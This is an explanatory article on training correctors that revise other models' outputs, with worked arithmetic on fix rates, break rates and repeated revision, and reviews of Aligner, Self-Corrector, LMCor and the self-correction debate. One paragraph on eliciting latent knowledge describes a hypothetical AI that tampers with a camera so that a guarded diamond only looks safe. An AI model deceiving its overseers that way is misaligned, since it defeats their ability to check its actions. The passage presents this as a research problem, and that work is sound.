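# Training correctors to fix flawed model outputs while preserving correct content

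## What a corrector is and what it is asked to do

A corrector is a language model trained to read a question and another model's answer, then write a better answer. Developers who want a model to be more accurate, helpful or safe usually retrain it. Retraining is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it when a company offers the model only through an interface. A corrector needs only the first model's text. Much of the evidence about correctors comes from two systems built at Peking University. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) describes a corrector that rewrites whole answers, and *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) describes a successor that works one sentence at a time.

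Suppose someone asks why the Moon has phases, and a model replies, "The Moon gives off no light of its own. It runs through its phases about once a month. The phases appear when the Earth's shadow falls across it." The first two sentences are correct, but the third is false. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, while the phases come from changes in how much of the Moon's sunlit half faces us.

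A corrector can copy all three sentences, leaving the error in place, rewrite only the flawed sentence and copy the other two, or rewrite the whole answer. Rewriting the whole answer may remove the error about the shadow but introduce a new one. For example, the new text might change the length of the cycle of phases from the correct 29.5 days to 27.3 days, which is the Moon's orbital period measured against the stars.

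The model that writes the draft is called the upstream model. Its weights stay fixed, and it may be far stronger than the corrector. Ji and colleagues used correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to revise the outputs of eleven upstream models from 2023, including GPT-4.

### The correction triple and its loss

Correctors learn by supervised fine-tuning. Developers start with a model that already predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, show it inputs paired with target outputs, and adjust its weights to make the targets more probable. For an ordinary assistant, the input is a question and the target is a good answer. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

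A corrector's training example has three parts, and so goes by the name of correction triple: a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The loss for one triple is

−log μ(corrected answer | original answer, question)

where μ is the probability that the corrector assigns to the corrected answer after reading the other two parts. Training minimises the average over all triples. The logarithm for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so copied words and new words count alike. Copied words are easier to learn, since they already stand in the input. In a triple made from the Moon answer, most of the difficulty would sit in the last sentence.

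With this formula, the corrector learns to imitate whoever wrote the corrected answers, including how often they left a draft unchanged. The formula has no term for truth or for changing as little as possible. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise drafts according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They kept drafts that already met the principles, so in some of their triples the draft and the corrected answer are identical.

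They also tie the loss to ordinary fine-tuning. Treat the upstream model and the corrector as one system. The probability that this system ends on a given corrected answer is a sum over every draft the upstream model might have written, and a single term of the sum cannot exceed the whole. Taking minus logarithms gives

−log P(corrected | question) ≤ −log μ(corrected | original, question) − log π(original | question)

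where π is the upstream model's probability of writing the original answer. The corrector has no influence on the last term, so training it lowers a ceiling on the fine-tuning loss of the combined system. The ceiling may be very high, however. A draft of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, adds about 69 to the right-hand side. Ji and colleagues also drew their training drafts from open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna and then used the corrector behind GPT-4, which might have been most unlikely to write those drafts. The inequality makes the loss a reasonable thing to minimise. It is no guarantee of good corrections.

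### Self-revision, critics and reward models

Many published results on "self-correction" come from giving a model its own answer and prompting it to reconsider. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested two common forms of this, one in which the model goes straight to a revised answer and one in which it first writes a critique. Neither involves training, and the same weights that produced the error are used to detect it. An external corrector has different weights, trained on thousands of drafts and their repairs. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) falls between these two approaches. It fine-tuned models on a question, a first answer that might be right or wrong, and the final answer to give. These are essentially correction triples, with the model serving as its own upstream model. The recent findings about prompted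 self-revision apply to trained correctors only by analogy.

A critic comments on an answer without changing it. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around a critic at IBM Research. The critic splits an answer into single claims, retrieves relevant passages for each, and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In the paper's worked example, it marked two claims as true, two as false and one as unverified. A separate general-purpose model, prompted but not trained for the job, then rewrote the answer using those marks. Factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, rose from 0.42 to 0.93, and one false claim remained. Finding a flaw and repairing it can therefore fail independently. A trained corrector does both in one pass and gives no reasons, so a reader can infer what it treated as a flaw only from what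 it changed.

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers use the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several drafts. If every draft attributes the phases of the Moon to the Earth's shadow, even a perfect reward model can only choose among wrong answers, whereas a corrector can write a sentence that none of the drafts contained.

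### Why a small corrector might be enough

A corrector with 7 billion parameters can improve the work of a model many times its size. Ji and colleagues argue that this is possible because changing an answer takes less capacity than writing one. The draft already supplies the topic, the structure and most of the facts, so the corrector can concentrate on where the draft falls short. Older work by Welleck and colleagues also suggests this. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that they trained separate correctors for writing mathematical programs, composing text around required words and reducing toxicity. When paired with a larger generator than the one it was trained with, their corrector worked about as well as one newly trained for the larger generator.

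The argument is strongest where a flaw can be seen in the output itself. Stav and colleagues tested models on a logic task, finding values that make a formula true, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Across five models, prompted self-revision removed about 66% of first-pass errors on average and spoiled a right answer in at most 2.1% of all questions. On their benchmarks of harder reasoning and expert knowledge, where checking is less mechanical, the share of spoiled answers reached 13.25%. These models were revising their own answers, so the results bear on the general idea that checking takes little work, not on small correctors in particular.

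The idea that a small corrector suffices looks doubtful for factual errors. The false sentence about the Moon is fluent, relevant and polite, so a corrector that lacks the right explanation can't tell which of the three sentences to change. A small model might therefore be good at softening a harsh reply or turning a needless refusal into an answer, but poor at correcting facts. The idea is best treated as a hypothesis and tested separately for each kind of flaw.

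### Fixes, breaks and needless rewriting

Where answers are plainly right or wrong, two rates describe a corrector. The fix rate is the share of wrong drafts that it makes right. The break rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Papers report these rates under different names. Yang and colleagues use a Critique Score, which equals the fix rate, and a Confidence Level, which is one minus the break rate. Zhang (2026) calls the two rates RecoveryRate and HarmRate in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*

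Zhang prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to revise its own answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. His counts show why a single figure is not enough.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 |

Accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. The model fixed 381 of the 1,089 answers that were wrong at first, a fix rate of 35.0%, and broke 44 of the 230 that were right, a break rate of 19.1%. The broken answers had little effect on overall accuracy because only 230 of the 1,319 first answers were right.

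Fix and break rates depend on the denominator used. Stav and colleagues report both as shares of all questions. By that measure, Zhang's 44 broken answers give a break rate of 3.3% instead of 19.1%.

The two rates also tend to move together. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct a prompt that urged it to look for errors, its average fix rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, and its break rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. Encouraging more changes is an easy way to raise the fix rate, but raising it without also raising the break rate is hard.

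Over-correction is broader than breaking because it includes any rewriting of acceptable content, whether or not the new version is wrong. If the corrector had changed "about once a month" to "roughly every four weeks", the Moon answer would have stayed acceptable, but the edit would have been needless. Such edits make a corrector's output harder to check against the draft, and each one could introduce an error. The problem is well known to researchers on grammar correction. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) addresses it by generating several corrected versions of a sentence and keeping the edits that enough of them share.

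One way to measure over-correction is to give the system error-free text. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in professional Chinese writing, counts edits per 100 characters, and the ideal on such text is zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters in one retrieval set-up and 0.391 in an agent framework. Over-correction can also occur in tasks with no strictly right answer, where a break rate would be meaningless. In the word game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its own clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

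### The net preference rate

Qualities like helpfulness can't be checked against a reference answer, so researchers show a judge, human or machine, the draft and the corrected version and ask which is better. Ji and colleagues summarise the verdicts as a net preference rate, which is the corrected version's wins minus its losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. With 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties, the rate is (60 − 30) / 100, or +30%.

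The 30% figure measures how much more often the corrected answers win than lose, not how much better they are. The judge records only which answer is preferable, so 60 trivial improvements and 60 dramatic ones give the same figure. The ordinary win rate here is 60%, because it does not subtract losses. The headline claim that the 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% likewise means that, averaged over two sets of questions, the corrected version won 17.5 more comparisons in every hundred than it lost.

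A net win rate hides losses, much as a change in accuracy hides correct answers that the corrector broke. A corrector with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties scores +30%, and so does one with 30 wins, 70 ties and no answers judged worse than the draft. The number of ties might distinguish the two, but Ji and colleagues told their GPT-4 judge to declare ties sparingly. That instruction pushes the judge to pick a winner even when the correction is nearly identical to the draft. These guesses cancel out in the net rate if they are unbiased, but not if the judge favours, say, longer text.

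### Latent knowledge and elicitation

Some researchers hope that correctors can also bring out knowledge that the upstream model has but does not state. Latent knowledge is information that is missing from a model's ordinary answer but that some other test shows the model has. Elicitation means getting the model to state or use that information, rather than supplying it from outside.

The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from the title of an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond merely looked safe. A model that correctly predicts the doctored footage must in some way represent the tampering, although nothing on screen reveals it, and the problem is to train the model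 to report it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in a formal treatment, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that "latent" here refers to what is hidden from the person who asks.

Researchers can now measure latent knowledge on factual questions, though their tests differ. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three open models to rank right answers above wrong ones. On average, the classifier revealed 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the models' output probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A 50-sample test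 would most likely miss such cases.

Lou and colleagues use "elicitation" more loosely, for the better answers that an upstream model reaches once a corrector has removed its mistakes. But a better final answer doesn't show where the improvement came from. If the corrected Moon draft contains the right explanation, that is elicitation only if the upstream model already had the explanation. If the corrector learned it from its own training data, perhaps from a revision that GPT-4 wrote, then the corrector supplied it.

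## The arithmetic of when correction helps

Whether a corrector raises accuracy depends on its fix rate, its break rate and how often the drafts were right to begin with. Take a set of questions with known answers, and let p be the share of drafts that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Of the right drafts, a share 1 − b stay right. Of the wrong drafts, a share f become right. Accuracy after correction is therefore

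p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Correction changes accuracy from p to p′, a difference of f(1 − p) − bp, so it helps only if f(1 − p) > bp. For example, a corrector that fixes 40% of wrong drafts (f = 0.4) and breaks 5% of right ones (b = 0.05) would have these effects on 1,000 questions:

| Right drafts | Wrong drafts it fixes | Right drafts it breaks | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 25 | 675 |
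| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 960 | 16 | 48 | 928 |

The corrector behaves the same way in every row, but it raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.675 and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.895. When more of the drafts are already right, it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break.

Equivalently, f must exceed b multiplied by p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this multiplier rises from 3 when 75% of drafts are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a corrector that breaks 5% of right drafts would have to fix more than 95% of wrong ones to raise accuracy. If it breaks more than about 5.3%, no fix rate is high enough. A corrector that improved a 2023 model's outputs could therefore make those of a much more accurate 2026 model worse, even with the same fix and break rates.

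Researchers can't work out the two rates from accuracy before and after correction, because those figures give only the difference between fixes and breaks. Reitich shows this with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number right fell from 191 to 183. It broke eight more answers than it fixed. Nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 could have fixed none and broken eight, or fixed all nine and broken 17. To find the rates, researchers have to check whether each answer was right before and after correction.

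### Confidence and critique

Yang and colleagues also use this formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They split self-correction into confidence, the tendency to keep right answers, and critique, the ability to repair wrong ones. Accuracy after revision is their Confidence Level times the share of first answers that were right, plus their Critique Score times the share that were wrong.

They asked eleven models from 2023 and 2024 the same question a second time, showing each its first answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, against 8.3% for the Llama model, but it had far more right answers to lose. At the Llama model's starting accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo's rates of breaking right answers and fixing wrong ones would have produced a gain of nearly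 five points.

To compare models with different starting accuracies, Yang and colleagues place revised accuracy on a scale from p² to 2p − p². The bottom is the accuracy of a model that fixes no wrong answers and keeps right ones at rate p. The top is the accuracy of a model that keeps every right answer and fixes wrong ones at rate p. A score of 0.5 means accuracy stayed at p. Llama3-8B-Instruct scores about 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo about 0.37.

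The scale works for a model using only its own knowledge, but outside help can raise accuracy above the top of the scale. In one of Reitich's experiments, the small model Mistral solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading worked solutions by Llama 3.2. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, while the top of the scale would have been about 57%. An external corrector that knows more than the upstream model could also exceed the scale.

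The formula holds by arithmetic for any set of answers once someone has counted the fixes and breaks, so none of this tests a theory. Researchers can use it to make predictions only if they measure the rates on one set of answers and apply them to another.

### Repeating the correction

Suppose the corrector's output goes back in as a new draft, and f and b stay the same. Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks balance, at bp = f(1 − p), which gives

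p = f/(f + b)

If we call this value L, subtracting it from both sides of the formula gives p′ − L = (1 − f − b)(p − L), so each round multiplies the distance from L by 1 − f − b. With f = 0.40 and b = 0.05, L is 0.889 and the multiplier is 0.55. Starting from 0.50, accuracy goes to 0.675, 0.771 and 0.824. Starting from 1.00, it goes to 0.950, 0.923 and 0.907. Accuracy approaches 0.889 whatever the quality of the first drafts. L is also the break-even point for a single round, so if the first round lowers accuracy, more rounds won't bring it back to its starting level. If the corrector never breaks a correct answer, the limit is 1 for any fix rate above zero.

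Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on prompted self-revision. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round, then predicted accuracy over five rounds. They used eight models and eight benchmarks but ran only some of the 64 combinations. The predicted and measured curves lie close together, but they compared them by eye and reported no average error. Because the rates come from one round of revision, the first round should fit almost automatically, so the real test is how well the predictions match rounds two to five.

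Two further checks are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct at values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they prompted the model with "Are you sure?" on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. The formula predicts this decline for a prompt that makes a model abandon too many right answers.

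A successor, *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does report its prediction error. It treats repeated revision as a two-state Markov chain, in which an answer moves between right and wrong with fixed probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted limit differed from the measured accuracy by 2.88 percentage points on average. The difference was at most 0.1 points on three of the benchmarks, so it averaged about seven points on the other two.

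Even the close matches may be weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues define the limit using rates observed during repeated revision on a dataset. An answer that flips from right to wrong must flip back before it can do so again, so over many rounds the two kinds of flip nearly balance. Rates from such a run will therefore give an f/(f + b) close to the run's average accuracy, whether or not a Markov chain describes the process well. Predicting a separate run from rates measured earlier would be a harder test.

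### Why real rates are not constant

The questions that remain wrong after one round tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of a set of wrong drafts contain slips that the corrector fixes 80% of the time, and the other half contain misunderstandings that it never fixes. The fix rate is 40% in the first round. It drops to about 13% in the second because only a fifth of the slips remain, alongside all of the misunderstandings. However, Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so the change can be small.

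Elsewhere it seems to be large. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that gains fell to near zero after the first revision, in runs of up to five passes. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model levelled off after one round with 20% of its errors fixed, while GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third round and reached 68%. The paper attributes this difference to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's. If that holds generally, a better upstream model weakens the case for correction by both raising p and lowering f.

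Rates measured on one mixture of questions can give poor predictions for another. Reitich estimated both rates on arithmetic problems of five depths and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mixture of depths, but 7.1 points when they were all of a single depth. Estimating separate rates for each depth reduced the larger error only to 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues tried to predict rates for individual questions, but found the estimates too unstable and used averages over each dataset instead.

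The rates also depend on what the revising model reads and how it revises. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested several methods on the same 393 wrong answers, and the methods fixed between 10.2% and 38.7% of them.

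A model can also fix errors by chance. On a yes/no question, any change to a wrong answer fixes it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* notes that on a question with four options, a model that rules out its first answer and guesses among the rest will fix a third of its errors. A fix rate of 35% could therefore reflect real skill on open-ended problems but almost none on a four-option multiple-choice test.

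In the first round, a trained corrector reads the upstream model's drafts, which resemble its training data. In the second, it reads its own output, so its rates may differ. The published tests of the repetition formula used models revising their own output, so the formula's limit is at best a rough guide for trained correctors.

Since the balance varies so much, a developer might correct only where the formula predicts a gain. Reitich tried this on a step in which Llama 3.2 solved problems again after reading Mistral's solutions. Using this step every time lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%. With rates from earlier samples, the formula predicted a loss at every depth, so the rule switched the step off. The rule is a useful safeguard, but this was an easy test because the step was so harmful.

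Zhang trained classifiers to decide from a model's first answer whether to ask for a revision. On yes/no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory because his records don't establish that every evaluation was independent of the training.

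### Correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector that works through an answer sentence by sentence risks damaging each correct sentence. If it damages 2% of them, and the risks are independent, a fully correct 15-sentence answer stays intact with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. For a 30-sentence answer, the probability is about 55%. To keep 95% of fully correct 15-sentence answers intact, the corrector could damage no more than about one correct sentence in 300.

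The share of answers that survive depends somewhat on whether the corrector spoils sentences independently. If the spoiled sentences cluster in a few answers, more answers survive, up to 98% in the extreme case. If no answer contains more than one spoiled sentence, 70% survive. A real corrector that spoils 2% of sentences could therefore break anywhere from 2% to 30% of answers.

However, correcting sentence by sentence can stop an error before it spreads. If the third sentence of a 15-sentence draft contains a wrong figure and the next twelve build on it, a corrector that sees only the finished answer has 13 flawed sentences to repair. A sentence-by-sentence corrector acts before the upstream model writes the fourth sentence, so one repair may be enough. If it has a 40% chance of fixing the third sentence and a 2% chance of spoiling each of the other 14, and the upstream model makes no further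 mistakes once the figure is right, the final answer is flawless with probability 0.40 × 0.98¹⁴, or about 30%.

These figures can be put into the formula for whole answers. If every flawed draft is of this kind, the system has a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 26%, so it increases the number of flawless answers only if fewer than about 54% of the drafts were already flawless. Under these assumptions, even a small reduction in the risk to each sound sentence makes a large difference. Lowering it from 2% to 0.5% raises the fix rate to 37%, cuts the break rate to 7%, and moves the break-even point up to about 84%.

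Counting only flawless answers is a harsh standard, because one clumsy sentence in 15 may do little harm. If we count sentences instead, a 40% chance of rescuing 13 of them gains about five on average, while a 2% risk to each sentence of a flawless answer loses 0.3. But errors that the corrector introduces can spread in the same way as errors in the draft. If every sentence after a spoiled one also goes wrong, the average loss from a flawless answer rises from 0.3 sentences to 2.2.

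### What Aligner's loss bound leaves open

The bound that Ji and colleagues derived on the fine-tuning loss does not guarantee that a low training loss will bring a good balance between fixes and breaks. The combined system can reach the target answer through any draft the upstream model might write, but the bound accounts only for the one draft in the training triple.

A small example shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose the upstream model writes draft A 60% of the time and draft B 40% of the time, and the corrector turns A into the target with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. The system reaches the target with probability 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. If the training triple contains draft A, the bound counts only the 0.30. Now suppose training raises the corrector's probability for A to 0.6 but lowers its probability for B to 0.5. The bound improves because A's contribution rises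 from 0.30 to 0.36, but the system's chance of reaching the target falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

The bound also does not show that the corrector copies correct content. The inequality holds for any corrector, including one that ignores the draft and answers the question from scratch. A low value means that the target answers are probable given the training drafts, which a model could achieve in part without learning to use the drafts.

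The loss is also a poor indicator of new errors. If a corrector reproduces a sound 200-token draft exactly 95% of the time and otherwise changes a correct figure to a wrong one, its loss on that triple is −log 0.95, about 0.05. A triple that calls for 50 new tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of about 35. Eliminating the 5% break rate would barely change the average loss over both kinds of triple.

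How often a corrector copies the first answer depends on its training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on training sets that varied in whether the first answers were right or wrong. When all of them were wrong, the effect depended on the task. On school mathematics, the model kept about four fifths of its right answers, and accuracy rose from 33.1% to 42.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it changed 94.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.4%. On yes/no questions, it reversed nearly every answer, right or wrong. When every first answer in the training set was right, the model kept at least 94% of its right answers on each test and fixed at most 8% of its wrong ones. Training on a mixture of right and wrong first answers raised accuracy on the yes/no questions from 62.4% to 74.0%, and the best results came when about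 40% of the examples had a right first answer.

All of these models had the same kind of objective as Aligner, so the objective alone can't explain the difference in how much they copied. To encourage copying, Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector on examples whose target was identical to the draft, then on their correction triples.

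## Experiments scored against known answers

Programs can check arithmetic answers and run tests on code, so researchers can directly measure how often a corrector fixes wrong outputs and how often it breaks correct ones. Many of the experiments used models released between 2021 and 2024, and their raw scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful for showing which training choices changed the balance between the two.

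### Learning from pairs of nearby answers

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, built a corrector called Self-Corrector without anyone to write corrections for it. Their method makes its own training examples from a model's answers and an automatic score. In mathematics the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the task is to write a sentence around a set of words, it is the share of those words that appear. Training goes like this:

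1. The upstream model writes many answers to each training question, and the scoring function rates them.
2. The algorithm pairs each answer with every higher-scoring answer to the same question. The worse answer serves as the draft and the better one as the correction.
3. It samples pairs for training, favouring those with a large gain in score and similar wording.
4. The corrector trains on these pairs with the same loss as on any correction triple.
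5. The corrector rewrites answers from the pool, its outputs join the pool with their own scores, and the cycle starts again from the pairing step.

For a draft y, the chance of choosing y′ as its correction is proportional to

exp(α · (v(y′) − v(y)) + β · s(y, y′))

where v is the score, s measures similarity, and α and β set how much each counts. In mathematics every pair gains exactly 1, so the first term is the same for all of them and closeness alone decides. Suppose a wrong program has two correct counterparts with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4. If β is 5, the closer one is about 12 times as likely to become the training target.

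One of the paper's examples shows why training on close pairs encourages the corrector to preserve correct content. A problem asks how many hours Jennifer spends in 30 days grooming two dogs, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The draft program multiplies 20 by 2 and then by 30, which gives the answer in minutes. The corrector keeps both lines and adds a division by 60. A different correct program might use different variables and order its steps differently, and a corrector trained on many drafts paired with such different programs could learn to ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. With close pairs, most of the target is already in the draft, so copying is the easiest way to lower the loss.

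However, the correction in each pair must score higher than the draft, so every draft in the mathematics training is wrong and the corrector never practises leaving a correct one unchanged. The closeness rule teaches it to keep the sound parts of a flawed answer, which is different from recognising a correct answer.

The paper's own test of the rule is weak evidence for or against it. Replacing the weighted sampling with uniform sampling lowered accuracy on a mixture of arithmetic problems from 78.24% to 77.25%. But the corrector received only wrong drafts in the setting that produced the 78.24%, so the comparison can't show whether closeness protects correct ones. Other parts of the method mattered more. Removing the requirement that the second answer be better than the first lowered accuracy to 62.35%, and leaving out the corrector's own outputs lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school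 mathematics problems, from 23.96% to 17.60%.

### Repairs and damage

Welleck and colleagues used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, as both generator and corrector. They measured accuracy once with the corrector receiving every draft, and once using the known answers to give it only the wrong ones. They did not report fix and break rates in mathematics, but these two scores are enough to calculate them. When the corrector receives only wrong drafts, the whole gain in accuracy comes from fixing them. If accuracy is lower when it also receives the right drafts, the difference comes from right answers it made wrong.

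| Test | Drafts right | Right after correcting all | Right after correcting only wrong drafts | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| Four arithmetic sets | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17.1% | 34.5% |

The MultiArith scores fit a test of 120 problems, which would mean that the break rate is based on a single correct answer that the corrector made wrong. On GSM8K, the corrector made about a third of the correct drafts wrong, but accuracy still more than doubled because so few drafts were initially correct.

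*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found a similar break rate in a later model. It fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, and it also favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one. In use, the model changed around 38% of right answers into wrong ones. The paper attributes this to the training sequences, in which every answer before the last was wrong. It used a majority vote or a separate verifier to choose among all the answers in the chain of revisions, without changing the model.

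Another experiment with Self-Corrector suggests that most of the damage comes from failing to recognise correct drafts. GPT-3 compared each program with the reference solution and generated feedback for the corrector, either describing what to change or marking the program as correct. Over five rounds, the gap between correcting everything and correcting only wrong drafts shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.6. This feedback can't be used in practice because it requires the correct answer.

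The same problem affects the claim that a small corrector transfers to much larger generators, because the corrector was given only wrong drafts in every test of it. The GPT-Neo corrector raised the accuracy of GPT-3, which has roughly 175 billion parameters, from 46.7% to 80.0% on the four arithmetic sets. For a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.9% on those sets and from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K. A corrector trained on that version's own drafts did only slightly better, at 92.75% and 45.92%. If the GPT-Neo corrector had been given all of that version's arithmetic drafts and had broken 9.6% of the right ones, as it did with its own generator, accuracy would have been about 82.7%, lower than with no corrector. The share of right drafts it would actually have broken might have been higher or lower. The share of wrong answers it fixed did change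 with the generator, from about 62% for the original GPT-3 to 40% for the stronger version.

The evidence for transfer is stronger in the toxicity tests, where the corrector rewrote every output. A corrector built on GPT-2 Large lowered the toxicity measure for the instruction-following GPT-3 from 0.275 to 0.023. With its own generator, it cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 2.6%, with a small loss of fluency and variety. However, the same automatic classifier supplied both the training signal and the final score, so some of the gain may reflect that classifier's quirks. In the word-inclusion tests, coverage rose from 91.4% to 94.6% on one dataset and from 91.5% to 98.8% on another. Correction stopped as soon as all the words were present, so drafts that already met the requirement were left unchanged.

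### Rewriting several candidates at once

In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained LMCor, a T5 model with 250 million parameters that reads the original input and five candidate outputs from a larger model. It can choose among the candidates, combine parts of them or write something new. It is trained to produce the reference text from the task's dataset rather than an edited version of a candidate, so training doesn't specifically reward staying close to the candidates.

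The larger model was PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, on three of the four tasks and XGLM, with 2.9 billion, on translation. The most useful baseline is the same small model trained on the same dataset without candidates.

| Task and measure | Larger model alone | T5 alone | LMCor, one candidate | LMCor, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction, F0.5 | 59.92 | 59.38 | 62.47 | 62.48 |
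| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-L | 45.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| One-sentence news summaries, ROUGE-L | 22.38 | 31.41 | 30.20 | 30.67 |
| English to German, BLEU | 17.32 | 23.32 | 24.51 | 25.15 |

F0.5 scores the edits to a learner's sentence and penalises needless edits more heavily than missed ones. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure overlap with reference texts.

On restaurant descriptions, LMCor beats PaLM by 7.8 points, but T5 alone beats PaLM by 7.2, so almost all the improvement comes from training on about 35,000 reference descriptions. On news summaries, the candidates made the small model worse, which Vernikos and colleagues attribute to the candidates' poor quality. The case for correction is stronger in grammar and translation, where combining the drafts with the small model works better than using either alone, because each contributes something useful that the other lacks.

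LMCor can do better than choosing the best candidate. On restaurant descriptions, it scored 53.4, while an ideal selector that always took the candidate closest to the reference scored 50.4. It also made the results less sensitive to how the larger model was prompted. Across three sets of prompt examples, PaLM's grammar score varied from 56.2 to 59.9, while the corrected score stayed between 62.3 and 62.9.

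With only 1,000 grammar examples for training, LMCor beat T5 alone by about 15 points but scored below PaLM without a corrector. It needed around 10,000 examples to match PaLM. The scores compare whole outputs with references, so they do not measure how often LMCor replaced a good candidate with a worse text.

### The dispute over unaided self-correction

There would be less need to train correctors if language models could find their own mistakes when asked. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, disputed several papers from the same year which reported that prompting alone worked. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. Accuracy fell for every model they tested on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and on a multiple-choice test of common sense. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9%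 to 75.1% on the mathematics and from 75.8% to 38.1% on the common-sense questions. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on the mathematics, and to 36.5% after a second review.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" traced the earlier gains from self-correction to the way the experiments were run. Some researchers had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose to 84.3% under this setup. Self-Corrector has the same advantage whenever it receives only wrong drafts.

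Other comparisons gave the revising system more attempts than its rival. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated an answer, they reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Weak first prompts also left room for revision to improve the score. An earlier paper had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a test of writing with required words. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without revision and 75.1 after it.

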